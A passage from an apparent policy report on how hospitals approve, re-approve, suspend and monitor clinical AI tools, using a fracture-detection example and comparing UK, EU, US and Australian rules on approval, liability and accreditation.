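If every update needed re-approval, the committee would have time for little else. A hospital with 40 AI systems, each updated four times a year, would have to make about three decisions a week. Reviews would become a formality, or useful updates would be delayed while patients got the older, worse version. Clinicians might also stop reporting changes if doing so meant going two months without a tool they liked.

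A high threshold for re-approval creates a less visible problem, because the register keeps showing an approval for a version of the product that no longer exists. Everyone who relies on the entry, from nurses to the hospital's lawyers, is relying on tests of different software.

The choice is easier if the hospital has more than two possible responses. Many participants in the workshop wanted regulation to match the response to the change, from a light review to full reassessment. A hospital can likewise log a patch, re-test a retrained model, and reserve a full decision for changes that invalidate the existing evidence. The system's owner and the data team would then handle most of the 160 updates, and the committee might see 10 or 20. The committee, not the owner, should set the limits for the re-test, because an owner who likes the tool may be too generous.

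When it is unclear whether a change is fundamental, the hospital should usually start by re-testing the system on a few hundred archived cases, which costs little and often settles the question. This works less well for language models and for changes in how staff behave, where a re-test is expensive or impossible, so a lower threshold for treating a change as fundamental makes sense in those cases.

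Many small updates can add up to a large change without requiring re-approval, even under a careful rule. Suppose Northfield requires re-approval if an update lowers sensitivity by more than two percentage points. Six updates that each lower it by one point would take FractureLamp from 92% to 86%, and none would require re-approval. Northfield's monitoring would trigger a review once sensitivity fell below 88%, but by then some patients would have gone home with fractures that the original version would have found.

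A hospital can solve this by comparing each new version with the one it approved, not with the previous one. The third update, at 89%, would then be three points below the approved version and trigger a new decision. Participants in the workshop strongly agreed that manufacturers should track cumulative change in a similar way, and that a change control plan should state when the total requires reassessment. They could not say when a product effectively becomes a new one, but a hospital only needs to know whether its own evidence still applies.

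The combined effect of small changes is harder to judge when no test measures them. A new layout, a slightly more confident tone and one fewer click to accept a summary could each pass review, but together they might lead doctors to accept summaries without reading them. If approval expires, as it does at CMUH, the hospital has a set date for reviewing the whole system again. Two years is probably a reasonable limit on approval for a stable product, and one year for anything built on a language model, although no study has tested either figure.

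If the hospital rejects the changed system, it needs a workable fallback. Workshop participants thought a change control plan should state when the manufacturer would return to an earlier version and how it would tell users. They also warned that going back to working without AI can be unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted to it. For example, a hospital that has let two radiologist posts lapse because the software performed well would find it hard to refuse the next version. Hospitals should therefore find out before signing a contract how long the supplier will keep the approved version running.

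## How hospital executives run the approval process

Northfield needs somebody with the authority to refuse a new version of FractureLamp or switch off the old one. Hospital policies tend to describe approval paperwork in detail but are vaguer about who can stop a system that is already running.

### One request from start to finish

Northfield approved FractureLamp on 2 November 2026. The consultant radiologist for emergency imaging would have applied some months earlier to use it on adults' wrists and ankles.

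| Step | Who acts at Northfield | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Clinical director of the department | Send the request on or turn it down |
| Risk triage | Digital safety lead | Set the risk level, which decides how much review follows |
| Specialist reviews | Information governance, cybersecurity, data science and clinical safety | Clear the request, ask for changes, or refuse it on their own subject |
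| Advice | Ethics committee | Recommend a listing, a pilot or a refusal, with conditions |
| Decision | Medical director, as accountable executive | Approve, refuse, or grant a short exception |
| Register entry | Digital team | Give clinicians access once the entry is complete |
| Use | System's owner, clinical safety officer or senior manager on call | Suspend the system at once |
| Later review | Ethics committee, then medical director | Renew the approval, change its conditions or withdraw it |

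Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Application Form for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows roughly what the radiologist would have to write. The applicant has to say which patients the tool is for, whether it will make treatment decisions or only support them, where else in the UK it is in use, whether the supplier has dealt with bias, and what staff will tell patients. The monitoring section is mandatory and covers how the hospital will audit outcomes, check accuracy and pick up adverse events that may involve the AI. The form also has spaces for two senior doctors to support the application, so the applicant has to persuade them too.

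UChicago Medicine puts every AI product through a single intake process and sorts each submission by risk before anyone evaluates it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems plan for 'digital equity'*, UChicago Medicine's chief medical information officer, Cheng-Kai Kao, says that even after the team finds that a tool solves a real problem, it checks the tool's accuracy, completeness and risks. Without a single intake, requests arrive through procurement, research projects and free trials, and the questions reviewers ask about a tool depend on how it arrived.

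Triage also saves a lot of work. Suppose Northfield receives 30 requests a year: 15 low-risk ones that take 3 hours each to review, 10 moderate ones that take 30, and 5 high-risk ones that take 120. That comes to 945 hours, a little over half of one full-time post. If every request got the high-risk review, the total would be 3,600 hours, or more than two posts. (These hours are invented, since neither Somerset nor Swansea Bay gives real ones in its policy papers.)

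Wrongly rating a tool as low-risk at the start is dangerous because the tool then gets little scrutiny. The applicant has an interest in a low rating, so someone else should set it, and any reviewer should be able to raise the rating later.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so a hospital should settle in advance who can overrule a refusal. In Somerset, three specialist teams must approve any AI software, and Mayne gives the trust's AI Ethical Use Review Group the final decision on AI matters. The group can refuse a model that breaks trust or national policy, but it is unclear whether it could also overrule a refusal by the cybersecurity team. At Northfield, the medical director can overrule a specialist team, but only in writing and with reasons.

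Hospitals also need rules for exceptions. Somerset's ethics committee can grant some exceptions, for instance to train a model on data that identify patients, and can approve practices that the trust otherwise strongly discourages, such as chatbots that give patients clinical advice. A committee suits these decisions because none of them is urgent, but it is less useful to a doctor who wants an unlisted tool tonight for one very sick patient. At Northfield, the medical director or an on-call deputy can allow this for a single named patient until that episode of care ends. If doctors keep making the same request, the tool needs an ordinary application.

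Neither Somerset's policy nor Western Australia's sets a time limit for decisions. A clinician who hears nothing for four months may well start using the tool without approval.

### Who has the last word

At Northfield, a committee advises and an executive decides, but other arrangements are possible. Swansea Bay's 2024 process added AI to an existing committee's work, and Somerset gave the final decision to an AI committee. Western Australia requires a named executive but lets each health service choose its approval route.

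| | Swansea Bay (2024) | Somerset | Western Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Medical Devices Group | Three specialist teams, plus the ethics committee for AI medical devices and new kinds of use | A clinical governance body, for clinical AI |
| Who can refuse | Medical Devices Group | Any of the three teams; the review group has the final decision | Set locally |
| Who can suspend | Nobody named | Nobody named | Set locally |
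| Who grants exceptions | Nobody named | Ethics committee, for some rules | Set locally, apart from exceptions to the state's self-assessment |
| Outside check on the process | None | None | Yearly return, with audits at any time |

Using an existing committee is the quickest option because it already meets, and a medical devices group knows about certificates, maintenance and incident reports. Krishnan wanted to keep deployment from getting "caught up in governance processes", and Swansea Bay's group could also advise on security accreditation and indemnity (cover for claims). But a devices group is likely to see only what people think of as devices, and nobody would naturally send it a general office assistant or a new feature in the mental health record.

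Somerset's approval process makes it clear where disputes are settled, but less clear who is accountable for the result. The director of strategic development owns the policy, but groups make the decisions. The data science team is one of the three approvers and also audits the register. Mayne, the trust's chief scientist for data and AI, monitors complaints about AI, which the ethics committee and the data security group handle. The committee probably understands the systems well, but some complaints will be about systems it approved.

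In Western Australia, WA Health requires each health entity to appoint an executive "AI Accountable Officer" to oversee its AI strategy and governance. The officer does not have to approve individual systems. Before a new use of AI, the entity completes a state self-assessment (unless an exception applies) and runs its existing checks, including those on cybersecurity and patient safety. The results go to local governing bodies, which can call in outside auditors. This flexibility suits a state system that includes a rural health service and a pathology laboratory as well as city hospitals, but an executive may have to answer for a decision that somebody else made.

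Once a year, each entity must complete a compliance return on its policies, breaches and system governance. The department's Digital Health Unit reviews the returns, looks for trends and sends back an audit report. Hospitals fill in the return themselves, so it will omit any breach they haven't noticed, and a problem that starts just after one return may go unreported for nearly a year. But hospitals do have to check their compliance regularly, and the department can audit one whose answers look implausibly good.

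Guidance from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, combines some of these ideas. HealthLeaders lists eight foundations from it, starting with accountability for executives and then a working group to set priorities, processes and policies. A committee of specialists is better than one executive at finding the flaws in a proposal, but much worse at acting outside working hours. When a committee makes a bad decision, the blame is shared among so many people that nobody feels it. A single executive can come under pressure to approve a tool that is expected to save money. Northfield therefore records the committee's advice beside the medical director's decision, so that anyone can see when the two differ.

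### Swansea Bay's two attempts

Swansea Bay designed an approval process in 2024 and, little more than a year later, reported that it had no formal structure for governing AI.

Krishnan, then acting executive medical director, took the first plan to the health board's digital committee in November 2024, after two internal quality groups had endorsed it. Under the plan, every request to deploy an AI tool would go on the new application form to the Medical Devices Group, which would also monitor the tools once deployed.

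Swansea Bay University Health Board set out its approval route in a flow chart. If a clinician wanted to add AI to an existing procedure, the Medical Devices Group decided alone. If the procedure was also new, the Clinical Outcomes and Effectiveness Group had to approve it separately. After approval, the clinician would introduce the tool, monitor it and report the outcomes, then apply to adopt it "as normal procedure". Requiring this second approval is sensible because it makes the first work like a pilot.

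The form was less finished than the flow chart. It was a draft with no issue date, and the space for the body that had approved it read "? COEG ? Medical Devices group?". Some pages still had the logo, reference code and June 2023 date of a form from Aneurin Bevan, another Welsh health board, because nobody had finished adapting it. The contents page listed a section on resources that the form did not contain, although, according to Krishnan's paper, the board must consider the cost of each tool before deploying it. The form ended in a yes or no with reasons, and had no space for conditions or an expiry date.

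The next paper, *Governance Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (John, 2025), is by the board's director of digital. Its heading gives the date as 22 January 2025, eleven weeks after Krishnan's plan, but the year must be a mistake. The board filed the paper under January 2026, and the footer gives the day as a Thursday, which 22 January was in 2026 but not in 2025.

John reported that Swansea Bay had no formal AI governance structure, dedicated lead or training framework. Several established committees each handled part of the work. Meanwhile, the board was rolling out Microsoft Copilot with more than 1,000 "digital champions", trying automatic clinical coding on neurology cases, and preparing a mental health record system with AI-written notes and predictive task management. The January paper does not mention the 2024 form or the Medical Devices Group's role in approving AI.

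The director responsible for digital systems did not describe the 2024 process as part of how the board governed AI, and there are two plausible explanations. The form may never have got past the draft stage, so there was no working process to report. Or the process may have existed but covered very little, with the group considering the occasional clinical tool and the digital department dealing with everything else. Krishnan's plan applied only to tools that "drive the clinical care", which would leave out Copilot and the coding software.

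In March 2026 the committee received a more ambitious plan, John (2025), in *Governance Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Update*, whose heading has the same wrong year. It proposes an Executive AI Governance Group as the "single accountable point" for approving AI, setting conditions, monitoring, and retiring systems. An executive sponsor would sit with people from clinical safety, information governance, cybersecurity, procurement, the workforce and the services that use the tools. John sets out three phases:

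- **Weeks 0 to 8:** set up the group, agree its powers, start intake and triage, survey staff and contracts to find existing AI, and issue rules on generative AI.
- **Weeks 8 to 16:** introduce standard templates and put two or three real cases through the whole process, including at least one generative tool.
- **Months 4 to 12:** begin regular reviews, train senior staff, and update contracts so that the board can pause or withdraw an unsafe system.

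The plan fixes the main faults of 2024. It covers embedded AI and office tools, gives low-risk uses a lighter approval route, and includes a trial of the process on real requests before Swansea Bay relies on it. Swansea Bay also wants to share templates and risk levels with Hywel Dda, the neighbouring health board, so that suppliers meet the same requirements in both.

The Medical Devices Group "will form part of the governance" for clinical AI, but John does not say whether it keeps the power to approve that it had under the old process. If the two groups disagreed about a diagnostic tool, each could reasonably think the decision was its own.

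The plan has no budget. John expects the work to need staff time more than new investment, but doesn't estimate how much time. Most of it would come from the specialists who sit on the group and do the reviews. That is a concern because they already have other jobs, and the 2024 process may have stalled for lack of someone to run it.

### Switching a system off

Somerset's policy requires every AI system to have a contact for reporting problems and, where relevant, a way for a person to step in when its output is wrong or harmful. Staff report incidents with AI medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, which passes safety reports to the MHRA. But Mayne names nobody who may take a system offline and sets no time limit for doing so. A nurse who sees FractureLamp miss three obvious fractures in a morning would know where to report it, but not who could turn it off that day.

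At Northfield, a system's owner, the clinical safety officer and the senior manager on call can each suspend the system alone, and the IT team has an hour to act. Only the medical director can restart it, after advice from the committee. Suspension is deliberately easier than restarting because an unnecessary suspension of FractureLamp slows the emergency department only a little, whereas if staff had to wait for a meeting to suspend it, patients could go home with undiagnosed broken wrists.

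Clinicians then go back to reading X-rays without the software. This is easy at Northfield because they already read each X-ray before they see the marks. Other systems are harder to work without. Without an AI scribe, doctors have to type their own notes again, so the clinic may need to book fewer patients. If a scanner's AI reconstruction is at fault, radiographers may be able to switch to the conventional method, but at a higher radiation dose or with a longer scan. Somerset requires a written plan for returning to the old way of working only for systems that act without a clinician's check or carry a very high risk. It also requires a backup for any AI in a critical function. Every clinical system's register entry should probably include at least a few lines on how staff would work without it.

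The hospital also has to find the patients the fault has already affected. Suppose FractureLamp began missing fractures nine days before anyone noticed, and the emergency department takes 60 wrist and ankle X-rays a day, or 540 over the nine days. A radiologist at Northfield reports every X-ray within 24 hours, so only the latest 60 or so are still waiting for a report, and those go to the front of the queue. At a hospital where reports take a week, about 420 would be waiting.

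Northfield can keep a suspended system running by putting it back into a silent trial to see whether the supplier's repair has worked. If the fault is a security breach, the software should instead come off the network altogether.

### Making staff and suppliers comply

The most direct way for a hospital to enforce its approval requirement is to block unapproved tools. Mayne says that where the trust provides a commercially protected AI tool, its IT policy should block the unprotected equivalents. This is the right order, because staff lose the public chatbot only when they have a replacement. Blocking works on the trust's own computers and network but not on a doctor's phone using mobile data. To cover phones, Somerset relies on its rule against using personal devices to get round the restrictions.

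Purchasing checks catch the larger systems. Somerset's IT procurement lead checks all new AI software against the trust's rules and takes any concerns to the ethics committee. If a supplier adds an AI feature after signing the contract, the product has to meet the same requirements as a new purchase. Free tools and software that comes with a regional programme never reach the procurement team, so hospitals need the intake process as well as purchasing checks.

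Audits catch some problems that the approval process misses. Somerset's clinical safety team checks once a year that AI systems in clinical use either display an on-screen notice that they are for decision support only or are certified to do more. To find out whether doctors are making their own decisions, the team would also have to look at how often doctors disagree with the AI and what happens when they do.

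Discipline is the least developed of these methods. Somerset's policy sets no penalty for using an unapproved tool, although it warns staff that they may be liable for the consequences. In a serious case the trust could presumably use its ordinary disciplinary rules. Harsh penalties might lead a doctor who has put a patient's details into a public chatbot to keep quiet, when the hospital needs to know in order to limit the damage. John's January paper makes the related point that staff who are waiting for perfect governance use AI anyway, where nobody can monitor it. A reasonable approach is to respond to a first, promptly reported mistake with training, and to keep discipline for people who hide what they did or carry on after a warning.

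### Who is liable after an approval

A clinician who uses a system that is not on the register is breaking the hospital's rules, and will find it hard to defend the decision if a patient comes to harm. Once the system is listed, a clinician who follows its entry can point to the hospital's permission, and the hospital becomes responsible for having chosen the system and set the conditions for its use. The supplier's share of responsibility depends largely on the contract.

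Somerset's policy sets out where the trust thinks liability should fall. The AMA published a brief on the same question on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that doctors can't be the only barrier between a faulty system and a patient when so much of the system's design and deployment is outside their control. In November it went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

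| What went wrong | Who is liable under Somerset's policy | Who should be liable under the AMA's proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician used the tool correctly, and it was wrong | Supplier | Supplier, and possibly a hospital that required the tool |
| A clinician accepted the output without the required check | Clinician | No protection for the clinician, since this is not the intended use |
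| The hospital required staff to use a tool that made a harmful error | No separate rule | Hospital, or whichever organisation required it |
| The tool used incomplete test results that the doctor could not verify | No separate rule | Supplier, and possibly a hospital that required the tool |

The two agree on the simple cases. Somerset's policy is weaker where the hospital is at fault. It makes the trust liable for models it built and for a product it kept using despite knowing it was biased. If a laboratory feed failed and the software worked from last week's blood results, the supplier and the doctor might both have followed every rule. Somerset's general rule would then make the supplier liable for a fault in the trust's own systems.

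Correct use is also hard to separate from misuse. Mayne acknowledges that suppliers will write human review into their terms of service, so a supplier can answer almost any claim by saying that the clinician should have caught the error. Bettelheim reports a similar result in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, where the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A clinician who did check the output therefore needs proof. If Northfield's software stored each nurse's first reading before showing the marks, that record would be good evidence.

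A hospital's policy also cannot bind a supplier that has not agreed to it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist broad promises to cover a hospital's losses. The AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Somerset requires the supplier to accept legal responsibility only for systems that work without a clinician's check or carry a very high risk. For ordinary decision support, its policy states that the supplier is liable for a tool that staff used correctly, but does not require a contract with the same term.

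The law also differs between the two countries. In England a hospital is normally liable to the patient for its employees' negligence, so a Somerset patient would usually claim against the trust, whatever its policy says about the user. American doctors more often face malpractice claims personally, which helps to explain why their association wants them protected from liability. The proposal serves the association's members, and hospitals likewise generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems. A protected doctor may check the output less carefully. Limiting the protection to intended use would partly address this risk, provided that "intended use" includes a real check of the output.

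Local testing can also increase a hospital's liability. Northfield knows from its own validation that FractureLamp misses a larger share of fractures in older patients, and age is a protected characteristic under equality law. Under Somerset's rule on bias, a hospital that knew about an unfair difference and kept using the product would be liable, while a hospital that never tested could blame the supplier. This gives hospitals a reason not to test. A court might judge a hospital harshly for avoiding testing, but the policy would be better if it made hospitals liable for failing to act on problems they knew about or should have found. Northfield did act, by adding its extra check on older patients' X-rays.

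## How hospital approval fits with national regulation and accreditation

A hospital may refuse to buy an AI system that the law allows, but it cannot make an illegal system legal by approving it. If Lamp Imaging lost its UKCA mark, it could no longer lawfully supply FractureLamp in Great Britain, even if the software had done well in Northfield's tests.

The law has exceptions, including some for clinical investigations and for devices that a hospital makes for its own patients. A hospital that relies on an exception must meet its conditions, even if the medical director has approved the system. The law also gives hospitals some duties of their own, which vary a lot by country.

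### United Kingdom

MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains that independent approved bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer must then register the device with MHRA before selling it in Great Britain. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.) Since June 2025 manufacturers have also had stricter duties after the sale: they must follow a written surveillance plan, report and investigate serious incidents, and warn customers about safety problems. They depend on hospitals for much of this. For example, Lamp Imaging won't hear about a missed fracture unless somebody at Northfield reports it.

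Hospitals in England also have to follow DCB0160, the standard behind Somerset's clinical risk checks, whether or not the product is a medical device. Suppliers follow a matching standard, DCB0129, and both must name a clinical safety officer. Suppose Lamp Imaging lists "software fails to mark a fracture" as a hazard, and its safeguard is that a clinician reads every X-ray. Northfield then has to find out whether clinicians do read every X-ray, including overnight.

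Mayne describes DCB0160 as part of English law under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Even a hospital with no AI policy would therefore have to assess the risks of a system that could harm patients. But the standard does not require an approved register, a pilot or a test of accuracy on local patients, so a hospital that wants these has to adopt them itself.

Device law in Great Britain mostly applies when a manufacturer supplies a device to somebody else, so a trust that writes its own model and uses it only on its own patients generally needs no UKCA mark. If a Somerset team wants to distribute an AI medical device outside the trust, Mayne requires the team to go through the marking procedure like any other supplier. Staff who want to rely on an exemption need the ethics committee's approval. This is a good use of a local committee, because a data scientist who shares a model with a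 colleague at another hospital may not realise that the trust could now have a manufacturer's duties.

NHS England also runs a national list of companies that sell AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology. The listed suppliers, of which there were 30 at one count, have provided evidence that they meet the list's criteria. A hospital can use the list as a shortlist, but NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it, which assumes that each hospital has some kind of approval process. HTN, a health technology news site, reports in *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025)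 that hospitals should also assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents.

### The National Commission

Britain's rules may soon change considerably. In September 2025 MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body whose chair and deputy chair are practising doctors. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its report a year later (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The Commission wants regulators to monitor AI devices throughout their working life, instead of relying on one assessment before sale. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

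HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes in some detail several recommendations that concern hospitals directly. Manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities, and the contract for a product would set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital must each provide. The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For Northfield, the contract might say that Lamp Imaging tests each new version on a fixed set of X-rays and that Northfield keeps a radiologist reporting within 24 hours. If either side stopped, the other could see which safeguard was missing.

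Health departments would also develop an "AI readiness" toolbox for hospitals to judge whether they can deploy a product safely. Hospitals that share their own methods would get access to a collection of other hospitals' methods. HSJ's *Trusts could face 'AI readiness' test* had reported a tougher idea, under which a trust would have to pass a test before using any AI. Self-assessment is weaker, since a hospital that overrates itself will pass. But a compulsory test could have stopped a small hospital from using even a low-risk tool until it had built a process meant for dangerous ones.

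The recommendation most likely to affect pilots is staged authorisation, which MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would be used under close supervision before it received fuller authorisation. The first sites could be hospitals that have shown they are ready. Such a hospital would be running its own pilot, to find out whether the product is useful on its wards, and at the same time the regulator's, to find out whether it is safe enough for the country. One set of records could serve both if the hospital and MHRA agree on the measures before starting. The hospital's register should record which stage the product has reached, because the regulator might change the conditions or refuse the next stage after clinicians have come to depend on the tool.

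The Commission also wants the public to be able to search safety information on specific AI devices, including adverse incidents. This would help hospitals as much as patients, because Britain's public device database does not currently disclose product names.

None of this has yet changed hospitals' legal duties. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the deadline for a full timetable. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and will consult in 2027 on which software counts as a device and in which risk class. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, expects success to depend mainly on whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to implement and monitor AI at this scale. Hospitals would have a lot to do under these plans, and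 some can't yet list the AI they own.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including hospitals. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to certify it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, stop using it and report the problem if it seems dangerous, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital with a register entry like Northfield's would already do most of this. The main new task is probably keeping the logs, which some hospitals leave to the supplier.

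These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves it to 2 August 2028. The Act separately lists AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency as high-risk, and the Omnibus moves the start date for those systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. One prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

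The AI Act's requirements for medical devices are uncertain, as well as their dates. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. Hospitals have good reasons to oversee and monitor their AI systems whether or not the Act requires it, but it would be unwise to design the whole approval process around the Act's wording.

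**Devices made in-house.** EU device law has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its clinical use. It may not make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must also explain in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well. The Brussels hospital notified the regulator that the assistant it had built for its health record was an in-house device.

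The condition about equivalent products becomes harder to meet over time. A hospital may build a model when nothing similar is for sale and find three competing products two years later. Its yearly review of the register entry should therefore check for equivalent products on the market. Since no outside body certifies an in-house device, it probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which leaves the hospital's own approval as the main check before use.

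A hospital can take on a manufacturer's duties without meaning to. Under EU device law, this happens to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that could affect its compliance. The AI Act will apply a similar rule to a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, or uses a general system for a high-risk purpose, such as a hospital that sets up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients.

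An EU hospital that retrains FractureLamp on its own X-rays without Lamp Imaging's involvement has altered the device, and would probably need to show that the new version complies. Choosing a threshold from a range the company provides is ordinary use. Use on children is harder to classify. A doctor who tries the software on one child has gone outside the intended purpose, but a hospital that lists it for all children comes much closer to giving the device a new purpose. An approval committee can catch this by comparing each proposed entry with the manufacturer's instructions. Narrower entries, like Northfield's for wrists and ankles, do not raise the problem.

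### United States

The FDA reviews many AI medical devices before sale, but Congress excluded some decision-support software from device law in 2016. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. FractureLamp would not qualify because it analyses X-rays. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests which antibiotic guideline applies could qualify, in which case the FDA would not review it before a hospital used it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to leave more of this software outside its oversight, including some programs that offer a single recommendation instead of several options.

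Crowell & Moring's *House Task Force on AI Issues Report and Proposes Healthcare Recommendations* (2025), a law firm's summary of a congressional report, mentions the federal Section 1557 rule, which aims to prevent discrimination through decision-support tools, including AI. The 2024 version of the rule requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. These requirements took effect in May 2025.

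The rule covers fixed formulas and paper flow charts as well as machine learning. A hospital that registers only machine-learning systems would therefore miss some of the tools it has to identify, which is another reason to include rule-based scores in the register. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* reports that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had evaluated it for bias on their own data.

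Much of the predictive AI in American hospitals comes with their health-record software. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health-record software have had to tell users how they developed each predictive tool they provide, what data they trained it on and how they tested it. HTI-5, a federal proposal published in December 2025, would remove this requirement, along with more than half of the certification criteria, to reduce the burden on software developers. Hospitals would then have to obtain the information by contract. A large health system can probably insist on that, but a rural hospital may have to take whatever its supplier offers.

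### Australia

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices across Australia, while the states run the public hospitals. The TGA exempts some decision-support software from its national register, on conditions fairly similar to the American ones, so WA Health asks buyers to confirm that a device is either registered or exempt. An exempt product may be lawful, but the hospital can't assume that the TGA has assessed it.

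The TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a government review based on a public consultation, considered both regulation and measures that need no new law. The states have relied heavily on the latter. New South Wales has an AI Advisory Service for its public health organisations, so a small hospital can avoid having to find its own specialists, though it still needs someone to make the decision and be accountable for it.

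Health services in Western Australia complete self-assessments, which go into the state government's AI register. The register gives the state an overview of planned systems that no single hospital could have, but its entries record the health services' own answers.

### Accreditation

Some pressure to check AI comes from accreditors, mostly private bodies that inspect hospitals against published standards. Accreditation is nominally voluntary, but it can affect a hospital's finances as much as a law can. In the United States, a hospital can use approval by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

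The Joint Commission has not yet used this power for AI. In 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group. According to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, the guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they tested their tools for bias, check the tools on local data before and after deployment, and train the staff who use them. The recommendations have no regulatory force, according to Fenwick, so a hospital could ignore them and keep its accreditation.

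URAC, another American accreditor, has gone further by creating an accreditation programme specifically for health-care AI, with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. To be accredited, a hospital must show an outsider how it governs its AI systems, which may reveal problems such as a committee that has never met or a register that nobody updates. However, hospitals that are already proud of their process are the most likely to apply, so the programme puts the least pressure on hospitals with weak governance.

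*New guidance on responsible use of AI* raises a different objection, that small hospitals may be unable to comply. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. A small community hospital tends to buy a finished product and trust the vendor, and it may lack the resources for an independent bias audit. If the Joint Commission made its guidance compulsory, some of these hospitals would stop using AI and others would only produce paperwork. It would be more realistic to require hospitals to use only tools that someone has tested in a comparable hospital, and to monitor them for obvious failures.

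Inspectors can also mistake a written process for a working one. An inspector who saw only Swansea Bay's 2024 flow chart might have been impressed. Inspectors would learn more by walking onto a ward, picking an AI tool in use there, and asking to see its approval, its conditions and its last test.

### Which class does a summarising scribe need?

Somerset's 2025 policy has two incompatible requirements for a scribe that summarises consultations, and neither matches MHRA's current guidance. The policy's table of expected device classes puts such scribes in Class 2a, but a later clause requires "at least" Class 1. An approved body has to certify any device in Class 2a or above, so a reviewer who relied on the clause could accept a Class 1 scribe on the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance, without the outside assessment that the table implies.

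| What the scribe does | Somerset's table | Somerset's later clause | MHRA guidance, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribes only | Class 1 | No minimum class | Not a device |
| Summarises, for a clinician to check | Class 2a | At least Class 1 | Not a device |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record, for a clinician to check | Class 2a | At least Class 1 | Not a device |
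| Suggests diagnoses | Class 2a or 2b | At least Class 2a | Device, probably Class 2a |

The clause was reasonable when the trust adopted it in November 2025. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* explains that, under the earlier national guidance, a scribe counted as a medical device if it produced anything beyond a verbatim transcript and professionals used the result for a medical purpose. NHS England's official notice for the supplier list, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required Class 1 status. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance departed from that requirement, as the Royal College of Physicians pointed out. The national position took some time to settle. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, which discusses the July guidance, still says that suppliers on the registry will "generally need to be registered as a medical device".

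If a company offered Somerset a scribe that only summarises, and the reviewer enforced the table, the company couldn't comply, because an approved body certifies medical devices and this scribe isn't one. The company could make it one by advertising that it guides diagnosis, since the MHRA treats a scribe as a device when its maker claims this. The trust would then have rewarded the company for promoting the same software for a riskier use. If the reviewer waived the rule instead, staff and suppliers would learn that the policy's conditions are negotiable.

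Setting the class too low is worse. If a hospital accepted Class 1 for a scribe that suggests diagnoses, the manufacturer would probably be supplying it without the certificate the law requires, and the hospital's approval would not make that legal. Somerset's later clause avoids this mistake.

The policy has a similar problem with systems that work without a clinician's check, for which Somerset requires Class 3 certification. The classification rules that MHRA sets out as most relevant to scribes put diagnostic software in Class 2a or 2b and all other active devices, including other software, in Class 1. A company with an autonomous fracture detector might therefore be unable to get a Class 3 certificate. Somerset is entitled to ban such systems, but if it intends to, it should say so explicitly. Otherwise a supplier could spend a year working on the other 15 conditions before finding out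 that it cannot meet this one.

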